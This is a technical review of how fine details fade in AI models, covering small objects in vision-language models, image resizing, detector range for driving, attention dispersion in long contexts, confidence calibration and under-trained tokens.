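Vision-language models usually pass all the patch vectors to the language model instead of pooling them, but attention layers still mix information between patches. The few vectors that cover an object therefore also come to reflect its surroundings. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, showed two models 2,392 objects, each once in its full scene and once with everything else painted grey. Between the two versions, the vectors at the object's own patches had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 in LLaVA and 0.68 in InternVL, although the object's pixels had not changed.

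Both models answered more accurately about objects whose vectors changed less. Large objects cover more patches, which makes their similarity easier to estimate, so Vilas and colleagues controlled for object size in the regression. At equal size, an object whose vectors were one standard deviation more stable had 2.1 times the odds of being named correctly in LLaVA and 2.5 times in InternVL. This is a correlation, and the researchers excluded every object that covered 3 percent of the image or less. A pedestrian at 30 metres covers about 0.2 percent of a driving frame, so the result may not extend to small, distant objects.

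Mixing can also help. InternVL named 91 percent of the objects correctly in the full scene and 76 percent on grey. LLaVA did better on grey, naming 71 percent correctly compared with 62 percent in the full scene.

Clutter can make an object harder to find even when the object occupies the same number of tokens. Shi and colleagues packed eight pieces of a drawing into one image, without shrinking them further, and sent it to GPT-5.6. Packing reduced the share of symbols the model found from 77 to 47 percent, although a packed image typically contained only four symbols.

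### Reading printed codes

Vohra and Xu tested how small a detail can be before a model misses it by having seven models read random five-character codes. Each code was on a small white label on a plain grey canvas, with a red ring around the label to make it easy to find. The characters came in ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, and the canvases in four sizes from 1,024 by 768 to 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. With 20 codes for each combination, they tested each model setting on 800 images. An answer counted only if all five characters were right, so a guess was very unlikely to succeed. The table gives the character height in pixels at which a model read half of the codes, estimated by fitting a curve to its results.

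| Model and setting | 1,024 canvas | 2,048 canvas | 4,096 canvas | 8,000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, default | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, default | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, high | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, default | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
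| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

Gemini's high setting has the same token limit as its default. On the smallest canvas, all the models could read letters 6 pixels tall or smaller. On the largest, the models that accepted the image needed letters two to four times as tall.

For Claude, shrinking the image explains most of this. The current limit leaves 1.74 times as many pixels per side as an older, stricter one, so letters should have to be 1.74 times as tall under the older limit. The measured ratios on the largest canvas were 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet, but only about 1.55 for both on the next largest.

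Qwen's results need another explanation, because the service that hosts it keeps the three smaller canvases at full size. The letters reached the model intact each time, but the height Qwen needed them to be still rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels as the grey area around them grew, so the loss must have happened inside the model.

When the codes were far too small to read, the models hardly ever gave a reading. Sonnet and Sol reported high confidence on 98 percent of these images, but that confidence was in their answer that the code was unreadable. A rule based only on reported confidence would have misclassified those replies.

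### Confident answers about real photos

Printed codes are an unusual test because a model has no plausible guess to fall back on. Vohra and Xu therefore also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos: 191 about everyday scenes, 150 from a set of very large images, 130 about aerial or satellite views, and 130 about surveillance scenes. Every question included the option that the image did not show enough detail to tell, and choosing it counted as wrong.

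The researchers sent each photo whole, then as an overview with four or nine overlapping tiles cut from the original. They also tried a two-step zoom, in which the model first gives the coordinates of the part of the photo that matters, and a second request supplies the overview and a crop of that part from the original. The tile column below gives results with nine tiles for photos at least 4,000 pixels wide and four for narrower ones. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

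| Model | Whole photo | Tiles | Two-step zoom | Size check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6 | 70.5 | 72.2 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 38.6 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |

Qwen received only whole photos and scored 71.5 percent. The OpenAI models scored low on whole photos mostly because the default setting rejected 215 of the 601. Sol was right on 79 percent of the photos it accepted.

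The relevant cases for silent degradation are those in which a model failed to answer correctly from the whole photo but answered correctly from the tiles. The detail was in the original photo, and the model could use it when it was larger. The Claude and Gemini models both chose the "cannot tell" option in about half of these cases. Gemini Flash-Lite gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 70 out of 100 in 48 percent of all these cases, and Gemini Flash did so in 43 percent. The figures were 9 percent for Claude Haiku and 5 percent for Claude Sonnet, because most of the Claude models' wrong guesses came with lower confidence.

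Some of these cases are luck. Each model also had between 8 and 37 questions that it answered correctly on the whole photo but incorrectly with tiles. Each model answered each question only once per method, at a low reasoning level, and a stated confidence of 70 may not mean the same thing for different vendors. Even so, Gemini stated a confidence of 70 or more for every wrong answer in this group other than "cannot tell", which is hard to attribute to chance.

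Some of these confident guesses probably come from expectations based on language. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) shrank a car in a small demonstration with three images and found that the logit for the word "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area. When they opened the description with "On the road" instead of "In this picture", the logit for "car" rose, even when the image was blank. As the visual evidence fades, the wording of the question can influence the answer more.

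### Choosing when to zoom

Tiling every photo uses many tokens, so Vohra and Xu tried to predict which photos needed it. Before the model receives an image, their size check uses the image's dimensions, the service's rule for shrinking images and the readable size from the eye exam to calculate whether a detail 16 pixels tall would still be readable. If not, it chooses a higher setting, tiling or the two-step zoom.

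The check failed on Claude and Gemini, where it sent at least 96 percent of the photos whole and scored 11 to 14 points below tiling, as the table shows. It did better on the OpenAI models only because it tiled the photos that the service would have rejected.

One reason for the failure is that reading half of a set of printed codes is an easier standard than answering questions about objects in a busy scene. In the everyday scenes, the median target was 36 pixels across its shorter side, far above the 16 pixels the check used, yet tiles still raised accuracy by 8 to 18 points for Claude and Gemini. Lowering the assumed detail to 8 pixels recovered about half the gain from tiles on Claude, with about half the tokens. A boundary measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the boundary on another, even for the same model and image size.

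On Claude, the model's own reply was a much better signal. Haiku had chosen "cannot tell" or given a confidence under 70 in 91 percent of the cases where tiles corrected a wrong answer, and Sonnet had done so in 95 percent. A system that first sends the whole photo and adds tiles only after such a reply scored 72.4 percent with Haiku and 82.9 percent with Sonnet. Both scores are within 1.4 points of tiling every photo, and the system used 62 to 70 percent as many tokens. On Gemini, only 52 to 57 percent of the corrected cases had such a reply, and the system scored 2.7 to 3.7 points below tiling every photo. Vohra and Xu recommend always using the two-step zoom for Gemini.

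Tiling can also make a model miss more objects. A program that rescales every drawing until its symbols are 44 pixels wide enlarges the symbols on big sheets but may shrink them on small ones. On one small drawing, it reduced the symbols' size from 2.86 tokens to 1.40, and the share that GPT-5.4 found fell from 100 to 75 percent. Shi and colleagues prove that splitting an image cannot lower the expected number of objects found if neighbouring pieces overlap by one object and no piece is shown at a smaller scale than the whole image was. The proof assumes that more tokens per object and less clutter never make objects harder to find. This assumption held in nearly all of their tests, but it failed when they sent OpenAI models images larger than the models' standard input.

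### Looking in the right place

Vohra and Xu examined only outputs. The replies show that a detail stopped influencing the answer, but not whether the model's internal vectors still contained it. To find that out, researchers need models whose internals they can inspect.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, asked whether models fail on small details because they cannot find them or because they cannot make them out. They grouped questions about text in photos by the share of the image that the relevant text covered. BLIP-2 answered 36.3 percent correctly when the text covered at least 5 percent of the image, and 12.1 percent when it covered less than 0.5 percent. Adding a crop of the region containing the text raised its accuracy on the smallest text to 55.8 percent. GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, improved from 65.8 to 75.6 percent on the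 smallest text. Because the question and the photo stayed the same, the improvement shows that small size causes errors and does not merely accompany harder questions.

The researchers then measured attention, the weights a model gives to each part of the image as it begins its answer. Some patches attract attention whatever the question is, so the researchers divided the weights by those the model produced when asked for a general description. They then divided the total inside the correct box by the average total for all boxes of the same size. A ratio above 1 means the model attends to the correct region more than to a typical one. The average ratio was well above 1 in most layers of all four models, and about as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

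This is good evidence that failing to find the object was not the main problem in those models, but weaker evidence about what information they had extracted from its location. A high weight means that the model draws heavily on a patch's vector, but that vector may contain very little about the word in the patch. The ratio is also an average and sets a low bar. In *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three newer open models to mark the relevant region on strongly shrunken images, and the boxes covered the target for only 19 to 62 percent of the questions.

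### Three places where detail is lost

Zhang and colleagues' crops came from the original photo, so they could contain pixels the model had never received, and they also spread the region over more tokens. Ge and colleagues separated these two effects using 2,753 cases in which a model answered wrongly from the whole image but correctly after receiving a crop from the original. For each case, they looked for the simplest intervention that also worked, and counted it only if the same operation on a random region of the same size failed to help.

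They tried reusing the vectors the encoder had already computed for the region, isolating the region at its existing size, and enlarging the pixels the model had already received, which adds tokens but no information. If only the original pixels worked, they concluded that the model's input had lacked the necessary information.

In the most heavily shrunken images, which had about 17 times fewer pixels than the originals, enlarging the same pixels in the relevant region repaired 47 to 73 percent of the failures, compared with 1 to 3 percent for a random region. Restoring the original pixels was the only repair that worked for 23 percent of the failures on a benchmark of small objects, 41 percent on a more varied benchmark and 50 percent on text. With images shrunk by a factor of 4, these shares fell to 12, 23 and 23 percent. The drone photo of the car ends up with 13 times fewer pixels, so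 a wrong answer about it could easily have either cause.

Reusing the existing vectors was enough in only 4 to 19 percent of the cases. This was the simplest kind of reuse, and a better way of reading the vectors might recover more.

The results suggest different remedies, depending on where the detail is lost:

| Where the detail is lost | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Only pixels from the original correct the answer | Crop from the original, or use a better camera or lens |
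| In the encoder | Enlarging the same pixels corrects it | Enlarge the region before encoding, or train a better encoder |
| After the encoder | The existing vectors suffice, or a probe can read the answer from them | Select the relevant vectors, or train the language model to use them |

The last two rows are not clearly distinct. Enlarging a region also gives the language model more vectors to work with, so success does not prove that the encoder had discarded the detail. Isolating the region can remove distractions in the encoder, the language model or both. Ge and colleagues sort the cases by how much effort the repair takes, not by its mechanism. They also supplied the correct region each time, which a deployed system would have to find itself.

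For objects, the benefit of enlarging a region kept growing until each side was 6 to 12 times its original length, well past the point where enlargement could reveal more detail from the original photo. This helps explain why tiles improved accuracy by 12.2 points for Claude Haiku and 5.3 for Claude Sonnet even on the 304 photos that Claude's service had not shrunk.

In the same experiment, Ge and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model assigns to its answer. They tested a policy that enlarges the region first and fetches the original pixels only if this probability is still below 90 percent. The policy kept 98 percent of the possible corrections with Qwen2.5-VL, 93 percent with InternVL3 and 81 percent with Qwen3-VL. Since the original pixels would have corrected every case, the remaining 2, 7 and 19 percent are cases in which the model assigned a probability of at least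 90 percent to a wrong answer. The share of these confident errors therefore varies widely between models of similar size.

Failures in which details survive the encoder but go unused, which Theodoridis and colleagues called cognitive failure, are the hardest to fix from outside because a sharper or larger image does not address the cause. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, compared tasks such as matching shapes and faces, and found that models did much better when the items had names. A model can use language to match items that have familiar names. When items lack such names, it tends to describe them unreliably, even though its vectors contain the visual difference. Training on the specific task improved performance, and the improvement carried over to new cases without depending on names.

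### How far a detector can see

A driving system has to turn all this into a distance at which it can still rely on its detector. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a measure for this. They first give each detection a quality score, the overlap between the predicted box and the true one multiplied by the detector's confidence. Overlap here means the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The Perception Characteristics Distance (PCD) is then the greatest distance x at which the probability that quality y exceeds a chosen threshold is itself above a chosen level:

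PCD = max { x : P(y > y_thres) > p_thres }

To estimate that probability, the researchers fit a smooth curve to the average quality at each distance, split the range wherever the scatter around the curve changes, and assume a normal distribution within each stretch. The probability therefore depends on the scatter as well as the average. If the threshold is 0.5, a detector with a mean quality of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 at a given distance has an 84 percent chance of passing, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a 69 percent chance. Only the first would meet an 80 percent requirement at that distance.

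The measurements come from 1,231 images taken on a test track in Virginia, with a red sedan and a pedestrian dummy at distances from about 4 to 250 metres. Jiang and colleagues averaged the PCD over many combinations of the two thresholds. In clear daylight, the averages for five models that outline objects pixel by pixel ranged from 36.6 to 107.1 metres for the car, but only from 5.9 to 23.5 metres for the dummy. On a rainy night, the averages for five detectors that draw boxes around objects ranged from 3.8 to 37.3 metres for the car.

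A sedan is usually no taller than an adult, so the gap between car and pedestrian suggests that a limit in pixels of height for one kind of object would not apply to another. A car needs about 50 metres for automatic braking at 62 miles per hour, and none of the pedestrian averages reaches half that distance. That comparison is harsh, because the averages include very strict thresholds and the models had no extra training on the track images. For emergency braking, Jiang and colleagues recommend thresholds of about 0.1 to 0.3, which extend the detection distance but cause more false alarms. A system could also set different thresholds for near and far objects.

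PCD has two weaknesses as a measure of silent degradation. First, a box with overlap 0.5 and confidence 0.9 gets the same quality score, 0.45, as a box with overlap 0.9 and confidence 0.5, so a low score does not show whether confidence was low enough to serve as a warning. Second, calculating the overlap requires the true box, which is available on a test track but not on the road. PCD can therefore be used to set a limit in advance, but not to flag individual frames during driving.

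How far away a detector must be able to find an object depends on how quickly the car can stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan et al., 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calculates the stopping distance in metres as s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f), where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and about 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A detector that reliably finds a stop sign at 40 metres is therefore good enough on the dry road but not on the wet one, even if the rain doesn't affect the image.

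## Long contexts

A sentence in a long document makes up a tiny share of the model's input, like a distant pedestrian in a photo. Shrinking a photo can remove such details, but every word of the document reaches the model intact if the text fits into the model's context (the stretch of tokens it can process at once). If the model then misses the sentence, the cause is how it moves information from one position in the text to another.

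### Attention spreads out

For each token, an attention head computes a relevance logit for that token and every earlier one, and turns these logits into weights with a softmax. It uses the weights to average vectors computed from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

The weights sum to 1, so a relevant token competes with all the others. Suppose its logit is 5 higher than that of every other token. Among n tokens, it receives a weight of

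e^5 / (e^5 + n − 1)

where e^5 is about 148. That is 60 percent of the attention among 100 tokens, 1.5 percent among 10,000 and 0.015 percent among a million.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dispersion eventually affects every attention head that uses a softmax over the whole context. A fixed vocabulary provides only finitely many input vectors, and the later layers keep everything computed from them within fixed limits, however long the text is, so the logits are bounded too. If the highest and lowest logits differ by at most δ, no token in a context of n tokens can receive more than e^δ / n of the attention, which goes to zero as n grows. They also trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its attention on the right item at those sizes, but the attention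 weights became more equal as the sets grew.

The proof doesn't give the length at which this starts to matter, because that depends on δ. To keep half of the attention, a token needs a logit lead of ln(n − 1), which is 4.6 among 100 tokens, 9.2 among 10,000 and 13.8 among a million. When Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's open Gemma models, the gap between the highest and lowest logit averaged 5.7 and 5.8, so a lead of 5 is realistic. Some heads were much sharper, with gaps of up to 14.8 in the smaller model and 32.7 in the larger. A head with a gap of 14.8 could give one token 72 percent of its attention among a million, so a few sharp heads may be enough to retrieve a fact from a very long text.

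### When one more token makes no difference

Dispersion makes each token's contribution small. Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) that the contribution can become too small to separate two inputs that need different answers. They compare a sequence of n tokens with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As n grows, the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close. The theorem assumes that the tokens' vectors are bounded and that positional information affects attention less and less with distance, with the effect approaching zero.

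The proof follows the last position through the layers. Both sequences end in the same token, so their vectors at that position start out equal. Attention then adds a weighted average over the context. The second sequence has one extra token in this average, but its weight shrinks towards zero as n grows. The weights on the other tokens barely change, because a shift by one position matters less and less. The two averages therefore converge, and the rest of the layer turns nearly equal inputs into nearly equal outputs. The same argument then applies to the next layer, which starts with only a tiny difference.

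Suppose an attention head attends equally to every token, reading 1 for each digit "1" and 0 for anything else. After 50 other tokens, a single "1" produces an average of 0.020 and two produce 0.038. After 5,000 other tokens, the averages are 0.0002 and 0.0004.

The collapse requires both assumptions and the repeated token. If the two sequences ended in different tokens, each would carry its own last token's vector through the layers, and the difference between those vectors would not have to shrink. Barbero and colleagues also show that the attention weights never converge if the logits alternate between high and low along the text, in opposite order for the two inputs. A different way of encoding position might therefore avoid the collapse.

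The theorem is compatible with the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely get different final vectors, since a difference can keep shrinking without reaching zero. In exact arithmetic the vectors stay different, but language models often compute with 16-bit numbers. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers between 1 and 2 are spaced 1/128 (about 0.008) apart. If a layer adds 0.0002 to an entry of 1 for one sequence and 0.0004 for the other, both results round to 1. Once rounding has removed every difference between the vectors that later layers use, the model can no longer give the two inputs different answers. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with even fewer bits to save time and memory, widens the spacing, so sequences become indistinguishable at shorter lengths.

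Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B how many ones a sequence contained and compared its last-layer vectors for two sequences whose counts differed by one. The difference between the vectors shrank as the sequences grew, and at about 50 ones it was close to the limit of numerical precision. It shrank much more slowly when random digits came before the final ones. When the model had to copy a long row of ones, inserting a comma at every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

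Google's Gemini 1.5 failed at related tasks. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached a length of about 300. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one helped considerably. The hint did not reveal the digit, so the zero must still have been available somewhere in the model, even though it did not determine the answer. When Gemini had to count ones, its most common answer by far was 100. This resembles the drift towards a constant that Kang and colleagues observed, although a round number is a different kind of constant.

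Gemini 1.5 and the first Gemma models date from 2024, so these results don't establish the limits of current models. The theorem still applies to any transformer that meets its assumptions. But it doesn't specify the length at which the collapse becomes noticeable, and ordinary text rarely repeats one token dozens of times.

### Counting paths

Individual tokens can also lose influence on the answer in inputs that don't repeat a token. To study this, Barbero and colleagues derived an upper limit on how sensitive the final vector can be to a change in any one token.

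In each layer, information can stay at its position or move to any later one. The answer depends on the last position, so the number of paths from a token to that position matters. In a model with three layers and five tokens, 15 paths lead there from the first token, 10 from the second, 6 from the third, 3 from the fourth and 1 from the fifth. Each path has a weight, which is the product of the attention weights along it, with an extra allowance for steps that stay in place. The upper limit on the answer's sensitivity to a token is proportional to the sum of the weights of that token's paths. When this sum is small, the answer loses sensitivity to the token, which is called over-squashing. The term comes from research on graph neural networks, in which information from many points has to pass through a few vectors.

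The path count helps explain why Gemini 1.5 copied the first digit of a sequence more reliably than the last. It may also partly explain why many language models retrieve facts better from the beginning or end of a text than from the middle. Early tokens have more paths, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to attend more to recent tokens. However, the path count gives only an upper limit on the response, and the actual response may be weak because thousands of paths with tiny weights may add up to very little. Barbero and colleagues also treated the attention weights as fixed to simplify the formula, although in a real model these change with the input.

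### Keeping attention sharp

Lowering the temperature, the number that divides the softmax's logits, makes the softmax sharper and can counter dispersion. Veličković and colleagues propose adapting the temperature while the model runs. Setting it to zero would put all the attention on the token with the highest logit, but in long inputs this is more likely to be the wrong token, which would reduce accuracy.

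In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) discusses Scalable-Softmax, a 2025 method that multiplies the logits by s × ln n, where s is a constant and n is the number of tokens in the context. If the relevant token's logit exceeds each of the others by g, that lead becomes g × s × ln n, and the token's weight is n^(gs) / (n^(gs) + n − 1). If g × s is 1, the token keeps about half of the attention at any context length.

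Sparse attention gives some tokens a weight of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. With one such function, sparsemax, a token whose logit leads all others by at least 1 receives all the attention. Irrelevant tokens then add nothing to the average, however many there are. This does not help if the model gives the wrong token the highest logit.

Trained models often direct much of their attention to the first token, which contributes little information. Xiang cites a 2025 argument by Barbero and others that this prevents over-mixing, in which repeated averaging makes the vectors of different tokens too similar. If a head puts 90 percent of its weight on a first token that adds almost nothing, only 10 percent of the average comes from the rest of the text, so the current token's vector changes little.

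### Recall lasts longer than tracking

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. They distinguish recall, in which the answer appears in the text, from state tracking, in which the model has to work out the answer by applying a series of changes. In one state-tracking task, the text describes 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and then gives a long list of swaps. The model then has to say where the balls on one table ended up.

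The table gives results for four open-weight models at 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Recall is the average percentage score on four retrieval tests. MRCR, also scored out of 100, is a harder retrieval test in which the model has to pick out one of several very similar passages. The state-tracking figure is an average over six tasks, in standard deviations above or below the mean for all models and lengths. The last row gives the scores for simple guesses, such as that nothing has changed since the start.

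| Model | Recall | MRCR | State tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 to 99.1 | 91.1 to 62.8 | 0.31 to −0.46 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.7 to 94.5 | 73.3 to 29.9 | −0.12 to −0.62 |
| Kimi Linear | 99.2 to 98.4 | 94.3 to 81.5 | −0.15 to −0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B (2507) | 99.8 to 98.5 | 30.4 to 26.7 | 0.29 to −0.40 |
| Simple guesses | | | −0.16 to −0.40 |

Simple recall barely declines at 128,000 tokens, so dispersion does not stop these models from finding a distinctive fact. The lower MRCR scores are consistent with the softmax formula, because a passage similar to the correct one has a similar logit and receives a large share of the attention even in a short text.

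By 128,000 tokens, none of the four models is clearly better than simple guesses at tracking states. The strongest models in the study start higher but also decline: GPT-5.6 Sol falls from 2.07 to 1.28 and Claude Opus 4.8 from 2.04 to 0.82. At 512,000 tokens, the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google score close to the maximum on recall, but they often do no better than simple guesses on three of the state-tracking tasks, including the cups. Each of these results is based on only 50 examples per task, and all three companies have since released newer models.

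The decline has other possible causes besides dispersion. A longer list contains more swaps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong. A model that applied each swap correctly 99 percent of the time would complete 100 swaps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Yen and colleagues also found signs that models do not work through the list in sequence. In a task about buy and sell orders in a market, the models they checked mostly scored within three points of their usual result when the orders appeared in reverse. The instructions told models not to rely on code, and models that reasoned step by step often ran out of tokens before answering.

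Some of the drops that Yen and colleagues report at 128,000 tokens have a simpler cause. Qwen3-8B falls from 59.6 percent on recall at 64,000 tokens to zero at 128,000, and the researchers warn that input and output together exceed some models' context windows at that length. One can easily predict such a failure from the token count, without inspecting the model's vectors.

### How fast a prompt fades

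LEAPS measures only answers. Xiang studied how long a prompt continues to influence the hidden states of smaller models. He gave a model two different prompts, each followed by the same Wikipedia passage, and compared the hidden states at the same point in the passage. Since the passage was the same, any difference had to come from the prompts. Averaging the difference over eight passages isolated the part that did not depend on the passage.

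This difference shrank roughly in proportion to t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. If attention were uniform, a prompt of P tokens would receive P / (P + t) of it, which corresponds to an α of 1 once t is large. Beyond the first layers, trained models had an α of about 0.55 to 0.7. With an α of 0.6, the difference falls to about a quarter of its size each time t grows tenfold.

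In the same architectures with random weights, information about the prompt faded from the hidden state more slowly, with an α of about 0.2 to 0.5. A linear probe could detect a one-character change in the prompt 512 tokens later in an untrained Qwen2.5 model, but not in the trained one. Training therefore made the prompt harder to read from the hidden state, even though all of its tokens remained in the context.

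Xiang traces the prompt's influence along two routes. Later tokens can attend to the prompt directly, or to intermediate tokens that have already picked up some of its content. Training suppressed the second route within about the first billion training tokens, which closed off many of the paths that Barbero and colleagues had counted. In one model this happened before the pattern of attending to the first token had developed, so that pattern did not cause the forgetting there.

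The size of the change to the prompt barely affected the rate of forgetting. In the last measured layer of a trained Pythia model, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for two sentences that differed in one word. A larger change produces a larger initial difference in the hidden states, which takes longer to fall below any given level but fades at about the same rate.

The passages were unrelated to the prompts, which limits what we can conclude from these results. When someone asks about an earlier fact, the question can direct attention back to it, and the recall scores in LEAPS show that larger models can do this across 128,000 tokens. But no question directs attention back to an instruction such as "never delete files" when it becomes relevant thousands of tokens later. In a further experiment, raising the prompt's attention logits to offset its shrinking share of attention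 stopped or reversed the forgetting. A mild version of this made models better at following instructions, but it also made them slightly worse at predicting text and led them to repeat the instructions in their answers.

Xiang's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and his passages ended at about 2,000 tokens. In trained Qwen2.5 models, forgetting slowed towards the end of that range, so extending the curve to 100,000 tokens would be unsafe. He also proved that, under certain conditions on the architecture, the difference must eventually shrink almost as fast as 1/t. But for trained models with prompts of about 30 tokens, this bound becomes informative only after hundreds of millions of tokens.

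### Length or repetition

Researchers often test the effect of length by filling the context with irrelevant text, and their choice of filler can change the result. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) studied an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose context began with a 4,200-token description of its character and values. He asked it a few fixed questions 50 times each, first in a short context and then after adding filler, and compared how its replies began.

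With little filler, the agent always opened its replies to two of the questions with "I", while the model without the description opened them with "This". At about 155,000 tokens, the agent also opened them with "This", as if the description had stopped working. Tanner measured the distance between the openings of the agent's replies to different questions. For three questions, all distances were at the maximum of 0.833 in a short context, but at about 143,000 tokens two of the distances had fallen to 0.793 and 0.804.

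The filler was one piece of bureaucratic text, repeated. When Tanner replaced it with varied text of the same kind, all the distances stayed at their maximum up to 150,000 tokens, and he withdrew the claim that length had caused the drift. The change from "I" to "This" has not yet been tested with varied filler.

The second test found no drift, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The distance is at its maximum whenever two sets of openings have nothing in common, so it cannot detect further changes if the sets still don't overlap. The study also covered only one agent and did not examine its internal vectors. Even so, the warning about filler fits the results from Gemma 7B, in which repeated digits made the vectors collapse much sooner than random digits did. A test with repetitive filler may therefore make a model's usable context look shorter than it is.

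### Whether confidence falls too

Neither LEAPS nor Xiang's study recorded the models' confidence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded it in *Last Step Matters*, for agents that answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. They had five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, rate their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. Average confidence fell from 77 percent halfway through a run to 65 percent at the end, but only 31 percent of the runs ended in a correct answer.

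Confidence was therefore far too high throughout, but context length may not be the reason. As the context grows during a run, the agent also finds evidence and abandons lines of search. On BrowseComp, one of the three question sets, the agent abandoned at least one line of search in 87 percent of runs. Confidence halfway through a run may reflect a line of search that the agent later abandons, so it need not predict the final answer.

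The results over time also do not suggest that longer contexts make confidence less informative. Stated confidence had an AUROC of at most 0.60 for telling successful runs from failed ones halfway through, but reached 0.85 at the end, when the context was longest. On a set of programming tasks, where agents changed direction less often, Li and colleagues found halfway AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78.

To isolate the effect of length, an experiment would have to keep the question and the relevant passage the same, add varied filler, and record accuracy and the probability of the chosen answer at each length. It would also have to vary where the passage appears, because models retrieve facts from some positions better than others.

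The softmax formula suggests what such an experiment might find. In van Buuren's question about AFC, the model's answer changed from "American" to "Asian" without the paragraph. Suppose that training gives "Asian" a lead of 4 logits, and that the paragraph adds 10 logits to "American", multiplied by its share of attention. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the paragraph is one token whose attention logit is 5 above the rest.

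| Tokens in the context | Attention to the paragraph | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | American | 88% |
| 224 | 40% | tie | 50% |
| 1,000 | 13% | Asian | 94% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | Asian | 98% |

In this example, confidence falls and then rises as the model returns to the answer it would have given without the paragraph. It is below 80 percent only between about 130 and 420 tokens. A system that asks for help below that threshold would catch the problem in this range but miss it at every greater length. If the system responded to low confidence by adding text to the context, it could extend the context past this range, where the model is confident in a wrong answer.

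## Rare tokens, notations and image types

A word's influence on the answer can fade in a long context, but a word can also be poorly represented from the first step. A language model receives a number for each token, not its letters, and uses that number to look up a vector in the embedding table. The model can learn a token's spelling and meaning only from training texts that contain the token. If there are almost none, the vector stays close to its starting values, and every later layer has to work from it.

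### Tokens with almost no training

Most developers build a vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. They build it before training the model, often from different text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) trace several tokens of StarCoder2, a model for code, to a single file containing a very long variable name in dummy Latin. Merging also leaves fragments behind. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username "TheNitromeFan" and also the fragment "TheNitrome", which rarely occurs outside the longer token.

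Land and Bartolo detect such tokens from the model's weights. Apart from weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step, training changes a row of the input table only when its token appears in the text. If weight decay shortens a row by 0.001 percent per step and nothing else changes it, the row keeps only 0.7 percent of its length after 500,000 steps. Row length is therefore a good indicator, and the shortest rows are the most suspect.

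Some models use the same embedding table for input and output, so they require a different indicator. Each training step lowers the output scores of all tokens except the correct one, which pushes the rows of unused tokens in a common direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector u, then compute the cosine distance 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖) for each row e. A distance near zero means that the row points in nearly the same direction as u.

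Both indicators only rank the tokens, so the researchers tested the most suspect 2 percent with prompts. Each prompt repeated the token being tested in a pattern that would make a normal token very likely to appear again next. The researchers confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1 percent in every prompt.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
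| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 462 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |

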